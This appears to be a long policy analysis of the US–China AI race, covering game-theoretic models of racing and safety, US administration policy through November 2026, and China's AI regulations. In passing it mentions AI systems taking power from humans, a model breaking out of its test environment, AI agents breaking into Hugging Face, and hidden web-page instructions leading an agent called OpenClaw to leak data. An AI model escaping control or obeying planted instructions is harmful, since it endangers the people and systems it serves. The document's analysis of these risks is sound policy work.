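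At 15 and 20 percent, racing alone is a bad idea, since the expected loss from disaster exceeds the value of winning. But a state whose rival is racing should still race, because −20 is better than −25. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither state can do better by changing course alone. This is a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

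If the risk of disaster is 15 percent when one state races and 30 percent when both do, each state does best by holding back, whatever its rival does. Even a state that expects to lose the race should let its rival win, because joining would double the risk.

The prize and the harm from a disaster are the same in every row, and only the probabilities change. Nobody can measure those probabilities, so which game the two states are playing depends on what they believe the probabilities are. A state expects to gain from racing alone if q is below 10 percent, and from joining a race its rival has already started if joining adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk. Leaders might therefore think AI very dangerous and still join a race, if they believe their rival has already created most of the danger.

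Restraint is harder for a state that cares about relative gains. In the Stag Hunt, a state that races alone loses 5 points, but its rival loses 25. If the state values each point its rival loses at more than a fifth of a point of its own, it will race whatever the rival does. A state that cared only about the gap between its payoff and its rival's would ignore the disaster, because it harms both equally.

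### Racing to the Precipice

States can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman with the first formal model of how competition lowers safety, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first superintelligent AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team whose capability minus its safety level is highest.

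A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus the team's enmity toward the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.6. It will, because it prefers a nearly 60 percent chance of a safe victory to a defeat that is worth nothing to it. The leader can foresee this, so it lowers its own safety to 0.3, where the follower could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. The leader wins, but with a 70 percent risk of disaster.

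At an enmity of 0.5, the follower has less reason to gamble, and the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. At 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Better relations therefore reduce the danger in this model even if neither team learns anything new about safety.

More information about rivals can increase the danger. If both teams know that they are level, neither can take any precautions without falling behind. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut safety, because a small cut improves its chance of winning only slightly and makes every victory more dangerous. Suppose that two bitter enemies could each have any capability between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk averages 67 percent,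 because many leads are small and a team with a small lead takes few precautions.

The safety level falls further as more teams join, reaching 0.2 with five equally ignorant teams. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it loses little by being careless.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, and that no team can consider a disaster worse than its worst enemy winning. The last assumption seems strange when the disaster is human extinction, and the newer models drop it.

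### The case that racing defeats itself

People who want the United States to race usually argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument. They also assume that states act rationally, understand what superintelligence would mean and care most about their own survival. They argue that if all this is true, racing is extremely dangerous for the United States.

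If Chinese leaders understood that an American project could put their country at America's mercy, they would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage it before it succeeded. They might not do so if they didn't understand the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that states understand them. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but secrecy is unlikely to work for something so large. China might also hold off because it expected to win the race, in which case the United States might well lose.

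An American project that survived this stage could still lose control of its system, and a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise other states could keep up. But growth that fast would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Finally, developers who did keep control would have unprecedented power at home, which could end the American democracy the project was meant to defend.

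This is a strong reply to someone who holds all the assumptions. But an American leader could accept the military advantage and still doubt that China would start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop research that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

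In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They start with the payoffs they believe supporters of racing assume, then change them step by step. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both race |
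|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The added dangers include war, misuse and AI systems that take power from humans. These dangers do not change either state's best choice, because they lower the payoff only when both states race. Racing is still better than holding back, whether the other state holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). In the worked example above, restraint becomes possible when a state that races alone also faces a serious danger.

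They get the same effect by making victory less attractive. A country with somewhat better AI may be unable to dominate one that is only slightly behind, and the follower can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, and the benefits of cooperation, such as joint work on safety, turn the game into a Stag Hunt. This is a reasonable reading of their arguments, but someone who expects little from cooperation with China could stop at the third row, where holding back is at best as good as racing.

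A supporter of racing can also point out that, in every row, a state does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they consider such certainty unrealistic. They argue that a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, so believing there is a race can start one. Whether this applies to China depends on what Beijing is doing.

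#### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad loss of control would have to be for a pause to serve both states' interests. In their model, a pause carries no risk, while a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that has paused. They measure the harm of a catastrophe against the benefit of a safe victory, so a harm of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

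Under the formulas, two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part will both race if the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the benefit of a safe victory, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 1.6, so an agreement to share the gains would make a pause easier.

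The model's result depends on how bad leaders believe a loss of control would be. A leader who thinks it could kill everyone would put the harm far above 9, while one who pictures a very bad cyberattack might put it below 1.6.

The model also suggests that a large American lead would not necessarily make both countries safer. Suppose the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. If the harm from a catastrophe is set between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the follower races, because the pause gives it a rare chance to catch up.

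Roussel and colleagues believe governments are coming to see loss of control of AI as more damaging. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that public concern has grown, but most of the government action they describe dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office.

#### Pacing over time

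A race lasts for years, and each side can respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two firms, although they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment. Knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's AI goes beyond what this knowledge can make safe, a disaster could happen that would end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means slowing down to let safety knowledge keep up.

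The outcome depends on how quickly a race would become dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm gains twice as much from its own progress as it loses from its rival's. If the average rate of disaster in a race is below 0.5, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are stable, much as in a Stag Hunt. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

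When the danger is low, the result differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma because both firms prefer racing to slowing down together. Progress makes both of them richer, and neither counts the harm a disaster would do to others. Slowing down would make everyone safer, but the firms would lose money.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm that waits for the research gives up less growth. If safety knowledge advances at 90 percent of top speed, the two limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to hold the firms back.

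The worked example above suggests the opposite. If better safety methods cut the risks from 15 and 20 percent to 5 and 10 percent, the Stag Hunt would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and two states that had held back would start to race. Both effects are plausible. Safety research favours restraint when it speeds up careful development, but it favours racing when it mainly makes careless development less likely to end in disaster.

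Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share safety research even without an agreement, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety research could have some of the unwanted effect just described, but it seems worth the risk if the rival is going to build the system anyway.

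Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information than *Racing to the Precipice* does. If firms can hide new models for a time, a firm can speed up in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At medium levels of danger, pacing therefore works only if models can't stay hidden for long. At high levels, it works however long they stay hidden, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm whose rival can't see its progress.

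The two models differ in what competitors learn about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are and cut safety when the contest is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether their rivals are keeping to the slower pace and can respond if they are not. A government would ideally want to know that its rival has stopped without learning how far the rival had got, but an inspector who can check that work has stopped will probably also learn something about the rival's progress.

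### Why leaders may race anyway

The agreement among these five papers is weaker evidence than it seems. Leonard Dung co-wrote three of them, and two employees of the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, co-wrote the moratorium model. More importantly, governments may not resemble the players in the models.

Leaders may doubt the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against losing control. One sceptical government can be enough to cause a race. Suppose Beijing believes the risks in the worked example are 15 and 20 percent, while Washington believes they are 5 and 10. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing will see this and race too, although it would have held back if it had trusted Washington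 to do the same. The result is the same if the roles are reversed.

Governments also struggle to show that their worry is sincere. A warning about the dangers of AI is easy to issue and might be a trick to slow a rival down. Incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face are more convincing, because both governments can examine them and neither invented them. But an incident that did limited damage may persuade a sceptic that the dangers are manageable.

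Governments can also gain a great deal from AI that is far short of superintelligence. Better models already help to write software and find flaws in an enemy's networks, and a country that holds back loses these benefits now. Arguments against racing largely leave them out. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count competition for ordinary economic benefits as a race at all. These distinctions are reasonable, but the same chips, researchers and methods are used for ordinary AI and for superintelligence. A government could follow their advice, never decide to build superintelligence, and still end up building it through a series of profitable improvements.

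Suppose that in the worked example each step takes a year and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster if one state races and 2 percent if both do, with the same prize as before. Racing is the better choice for each state every year. But if both race for ten years, the chance of a disaster reaches about 18 percent, which both might have rejected in a single decision. Yearly steps also let each state punish the other's racing the following year, and fear of this can support restraint if each can see what the other is doing.

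Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that states are not single actors, and point out that the party in power in the United States faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer policies that bring benefits sooner. A president who slows AI development will face the drawbacks while in office, but the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, perhaps under a successor.

A company may have reason to race even when its country does not. Suppose an American company stands to gain or lose 10, as the country does, but would bear only 20 of the 100 lost in a disaster. If the risk of disaster is 15 percent when one side races and 20 percent when both do, the country is in a Stag Hunt and should hold back if it trusts China. The company, however, expects to gain 7 by racing alone. If its Chinese competitor races, it expects −4 from racing and −13 from holding back, so it should race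 in either case. It may then tell the government that China cannot be trusted. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats that they stood to profit from. Some executives no doubt believe what they say, and a warning can be correct even if the company giving it has an interest in it.

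Voters may favour more caution. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute has an interest in that answer, and people who agree with the statement may still vote on other issues. But the polling suggests that an American president who agreed to a mutual pause could find support at home.

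## Why does Washington put development first?

American officials who put AI development first mostly believe they are protecting their country. They expect the leading country to set the rules for the rest, and they consider a Chinese lead more dangerous than the accidents that haste may cause. Trump held this view with few concessions until November 2026, when he said he did not mind "guardrails", days after his party lost the midterm elections. Some Americans instead want a lead because it would give their country time to be careful.

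### The case for American primacy

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. According to the plan's introduction, which Asia Times quotes, the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. In May 2026 Bessent applied the same idea to safety. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and said the United States would start from its own best practices and values and "roll those out to the world".

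Leading in AI does give the United States some influence over the rules, since anyone who rents an American model also gets the safeguards its developer built in. But a government can also set rules without leading. The European Union has no frontier model, yet its AI Act already imposes duties on the developers of large models, who want European customers. The United States would also need rules of its own before it could spread them, which is awkward for an administration that opposes most regulation.

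A second argument for developing AI quickly is that an authoritarian government might otherwise become dominant. According to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, watch people and spread propaganda abroad. Someone who fears that such a regime could become dominant can accept that speed is risky and still prefer it, because a dominant dictatorship might last for generations, whereas engineers can repair most faults in a model.

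Whether that follows depends on how long a Chinese lead would last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down makes a lasting Chinese lead 10 percentage points more likely, and that such a lead would do the United States 50 units of harm. The expected harm from slowing down is then 5 units. If speed adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm from speed is only 2 units, so speed is the better choice. But if China would lead for just a year or two and the harm would be 10 units, the expected harm from slowing down is 1 unit, and caution is better. Officials who disagree about speed often do so because they estimate one of these quantities differently.

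Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, doubt that the United States can prevent China from building very powerful AI. They argue that China has plenty of skilled engineers and that chip restrictions only delay it. They also warn that pursuing supremacy could create the rival that Washington fears. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might neglect safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or build a huge data centre faster than the United States could. A supporter of primacy could answer that even a delay is valuable if the United States uses it well.

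Bessent gave a more practical reason in November 2026, after he returned from Shenzhen. He argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer networks, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A better model can find a flaw in a bank's software before an attacker's model does, so the bank can fix it first. After Anthropic built Mythos, a model that is very good at finding such flaws, Bessent's Treasury Department worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed theirs, and it planned to do the same with smaller banks.

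This is probably the best of the three arguments, but an American lead protects only the organisations that use the better models. Even Kimi K3, which trails the best American models, can attack small, poorly defended company networks. A hospital that has not updated its software gains little from the existence of a better American model. An American lead also does not protect anyone from American models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models.

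### From Biden's order to the defence memo

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, in an order that cancelled many of Biden's, according to a note to the US Code on CustomsMobile. Three days later he signed a separate AI order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

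Vance took the new policy to a summit in Paris, where he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *Read*, and warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of the precautionary principle, under which a regulator restricts a new product until someone shows that it is safe. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets companies release products first and leaves government to deal with the harms that appear. That approach works well when harms are small and reversible, but it is much less reassuring for a model whose weights anyone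 can copy.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned these statements into a programme. It contains more than 90 federal actions under three headings, which *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan also addresses some risks, calling for CAISI to test frontier models for dangers to national security.

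The administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A federal law can override (pre-empt) state laws on the same subject, but Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump therefore ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge such laws in court and told his AI adviser, David Sacks, to prepare a single federal law to replace them. A company that must follow 50 sets of rules has a fair complaint, but the order attacked the existing rules before there was a federal law to replace them.

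The defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, stated the preference for speed most bluntly. It issued three memoranda on 9 January 2026, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech about them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

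In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its operators intend. Hegseth used the word just after a sentence about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement among the department's offices instead. Either way, he accepted more mistakes in exchange for speed. He was clearer in his speech, where he listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department was "blowing up", along with contracting and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The department's AI office was to define measures of AI deployment speed and report on them at least monthly.

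A soldier with no drone defence today may be worse off than one with an imperfect system, and military approvals can take so long that software is out of date when it arrives. However, Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon measures success by how fast it adopts AI instead of by whether the AI is reliable. This criticism seems fair, because an officer whose monthly report counts deployments has little reason to delay one for more testing.

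### The argument in autumn 2026

By September 2026 some of the people building frontier AI were asking for a slower pace, led by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and joined by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Trump rejected the idea. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported that he telephoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He suggested that critics of AI were helping political opponents or China. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that on 14 September he dismissed calls for regulation and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". In early 2025, by contrast, Brundage and Werner had taken his description of AI as "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood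 the risk of losing control of AI.

After Xi's visit later that month, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News, he also said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI, because a country in the lead does not open its work to others. He had just agreed to the incident channel, but the channel does not require either government to reveal how its models work.

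Three days later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies each promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could still find problems that a company's own staff had missed or chosen to ignore. But a company that breaks its promise will face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which it may prefer to falling behind a competitor.

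On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI largely as a national security matter, but it does not show whether the Force will focus more on foreign threats or on American companies.

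Trump sounded more flexible in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump said the risks were manageable and that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards. He said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position", according to bdnews24's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

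Trump added that China had no guardrails, which is wrong. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out in 环球时报's *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026) that China has specific rules for AI agents and for systems that imitate people. The mistake matters because Trump's condition depends on it. If China already regulates its developers, the United States could adopt some rules without weakening its position relative to China.

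It is also unclear which guardrails Trump would accept. When Douthat mentioned that industry leaders see a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity, Trump replied that the Justice Department could manage the danger. He also claimed to have told the head of a large AI company to prepare for prison. Prosecution can deter a careless executive, but it comes after the harm. Lautier concludes that Trump objects to every guardrail written so far.

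In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on the dangers, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump may reconcile his two views by accepting American rules that he can change and refusing international ones that he cannot. But if every government reasons this way, the only rules that bind both countries will be those that each adopts on its own.

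### Speed and a lead are different aims

People who call for American leadership in AI disagree about policy. Some want speed for its own sake. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, Doescher (2026) contrasts the president with "doomers" who worry that AI is too powerful. People who think this way see a larger lead as a reason to continue, because they expect each improvement to bring more growth and security.

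Others want a lead so that the United States can give up some of it to be more cautious. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. The two groups can support the same chip controls and new power stations for years, but once the lead is comfortable, Buchanan would slow down and the first group would not.

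Trump belongs with the first group by that test, since he gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down. Bessent is harder to place. The Miami Herald reported that in April 2026 he put the lead at only three to six months, which would leave little time for caution. Yet on 10 November, according to The Straits Times, he said he expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He seems to think Washington can talk about safety only because it is ahead, but he does not say how much of its lead he would give up for safety.

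Buchanan's plan requires someone to decide that the lead is large enough. That decision will always be easy to put off, because officials disagree about the size of the gap and a new Chinese model can make a large lead look small within a week. Whether a lead makes developers more careful is a separate question, to be judged by how they have behaved when ahead.

### Divisions at home

The federal government still does safety work. CAISI, which tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, is the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute under a new name, and in May Bessent said that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their most capable models. This work mostly concerns threats to national security, such as cyberattacks, which fits the administration's view that security means protection from enemies. But testing whether a model can break into a network is useful no matter who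 might misuse the model.

State governments have gone further. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has restricted the use of AI in hiring and in therapy. Developers can hardly build one frontier model for California and another for Texas, so a law in one large state can influence how they behave everywhere.

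States are also becoming less willing to host the data centres that any American lead depends on. ChinaTechNews reports that state lawmakers, after years of offering tax breaks, are proposing restrictions at a record pace because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In Pennsylvania, developers who want state permits must now get local approval first and make binding commitments on energy prices and the environment.

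Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations says in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. He also thinks the contest may depend less on which country builds the smartest model first than on which one uses AI throughout its economy. If he is right, safety rules that reassure the public could help the United States compete. Brundage and Werner similarly argue that foreign buyers may prefer American products if the United States also leads on safety.

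Congress pushes for both development and security. In June, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported. Republican candidates were trying to appear concerned about AI at the time, but Trump's attacks on its critics made that harder (Sargent, *Transcript*, 2026).

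The Treasury and the Commerce Department have disagreed over how strictly to limit China's access to chips. When reporters asked Bessent in May about approvals for H200 sales to China, he said he knew nothing about them and that Commerce made such decisions. Commerce issued the remote-access rule in November, but according to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. Bessent then played down his differences with Lutnick, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

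Both supporters and opponents of selling AI chips to China can appeal to American primacy. Supporters can argue that the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the standards, and that selling chips to China keeps its engineers dependent on American technology. Opponents can argue that the chips should stay in the United States because a lead in models is the best defence. The Action Plan's goal of dominance does not settle which side is right, and US policy has changed more than once under the same president.

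### What the November elections may change

Republicans lost both the House and the Senate on 3 November, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). They lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate (enikos.gr, *Τραμπ στο CBS*). The result was not clearly a verdict on AI. Trump blamed the war with Iran, the fuel prices that followed and his absence from the ballot. In CBS's exit poll, 44 percent of voters said they had voted to express opposition to him.

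From January 2027 Democrats can call executives and officials to testify under oath, and they will have more say over the budgets of agencies such as CAISI. They cannot easily pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump also needs them, because only Congress can replace the states' AI laws with a single federal one. A deal is therefore conceivable in which Democrats accept some pre-emption of state laws in return for binding safety requirements. Xiao thinks federal action may not follow Trump's remark about guardrails, despite public demand for stricter regulation.

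The president will keep control of many of the policies that affect China directly. According to STL.News' *Trump Addresses Midterm Losses in 60 Minutes Interview* (2026), the divide between policies he can pursue through executive authority and those that need the new Congress is likely to grow. He can continue the AI talks with Beijing, change the chip rules and keep Hegseth's strategy in place without a vote in Congress. A Democratic majority does not mean less rivalry either, since the Biden administration began the chip controls in 2022. The new Congress may well demand stricter safety rules for American companies and stricter limits on what they sell to China.

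## Why does Beijing put development first, and is it in the same race?

Chinese leaders say they give AI development and security equal weight. When the two conflict, they usually favour development, because they regard falling behind as a danger in itself. China has more binding AI rules than the US federal government, but most of them concern what AI services tell the public, and few address the risk that people will lose control of AI or use it to help make weapons. Scholars disagree about whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Its leading companies say they want to build it, while the government puts most of its effort into spreading AI through the economy.

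### The party formula

The Communist Party's formula is to "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全). When Xi set out his national security doctrine in 2014, he called development the foundation of security and security the condition for development. In theory, then, an official never has to choose between them. Some Chinese officials and scholars go further and argue that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity (不发展是最大的不安全).

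This argument has some force for a country in China's position. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that China believes American talk of security hides an intent to contain its development. A Chinese power company that relied on American AI could lose access to it whenever Washington changed an export rule. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean analysis, China's latest official AI safety framework lists supply cuts caused by foreign export controls among the risks inherent in AI.

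Better foreign models can also be a direct threat. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Bessent gives a similar warning about Chinese models, and the two warnings help justify each other.

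But the argument has no obvious stopping point, since some foreign model may always be better at something. It also covers only dangers from abroad, and faster development would not protect China from a Chinese model that breaks out of its test environment.

The official wording leaves room for either priority. One sentence in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives development and security equal weight, makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and calls risk prevention the starting point and the ultimate aim. An official could quote it to justify either approving a project or stopping it. The wording alone therefore predicts little, and the rules made under it are a better guide.

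### What the rules require

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Technical requirements from 2024 set numerical thresholds. In testing, for example, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse.

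These rules do not apply to AI that a company keeps to itself. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The laboratory has to test the model's answers and register before offering it to the public as a chatbot, but not if it only uses the model internally to write code for the next one. Someone worried about loss of control would probably want the opposite, because a model that helps build its successor may be more dangerous than a public chatbot.

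For some time after 2023, the CAC relied on yearly frameworks from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains. It did not hurry to issue more binding law during that time. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says the level depends on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the framework is not binding but may preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

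TC260 took loss of control more seriously in Framework 3.0, which it published days before Xi's September visit to Washington. The preface says that AI has begun to improve itself in a self-accelerating way, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Few governments have stated that worry so plainly in an official document, but companies do not have to follow this framework either.

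The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding and mentions AI for the first time. In the new article, the state promises to support AI research and infrastructure and to improve its monitoring of risks. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that studies AI safety from Beijing and Singapore, found in *AI Safety in China #23* that the article creates no new binding duties.

AI agents have drawn a stronger response. In early 2026, after an agent called OpenClaw became popular in China, the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could cause it to leak data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which was widely discussed on social media, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May, the CAC and two ministries issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk.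 Under the policy, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision, The Standard reports. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

The clearest recent case of a binding rule is the set of rules on AI services that imitate people, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and ban virtual partners for minors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that regulators had dropped some draft requirements that industry would have found hard to meet. The final rules still burdened companies. Shortly before they took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents.

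The government pushes for more AI almost everywhere else. The AI Plus programme, which the State Council (China's cabinet) published in August 2025, aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A plan for AI in manufacturing followed in January 2026. In their proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, party leaders called for the full implementation of AI Plus and only then for better laws, policies and ethical rules. Like Hegseth's monthly reports on deployment, these targets reward officials for speed but not for preventing accidents.

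### Content and catastrophic risk

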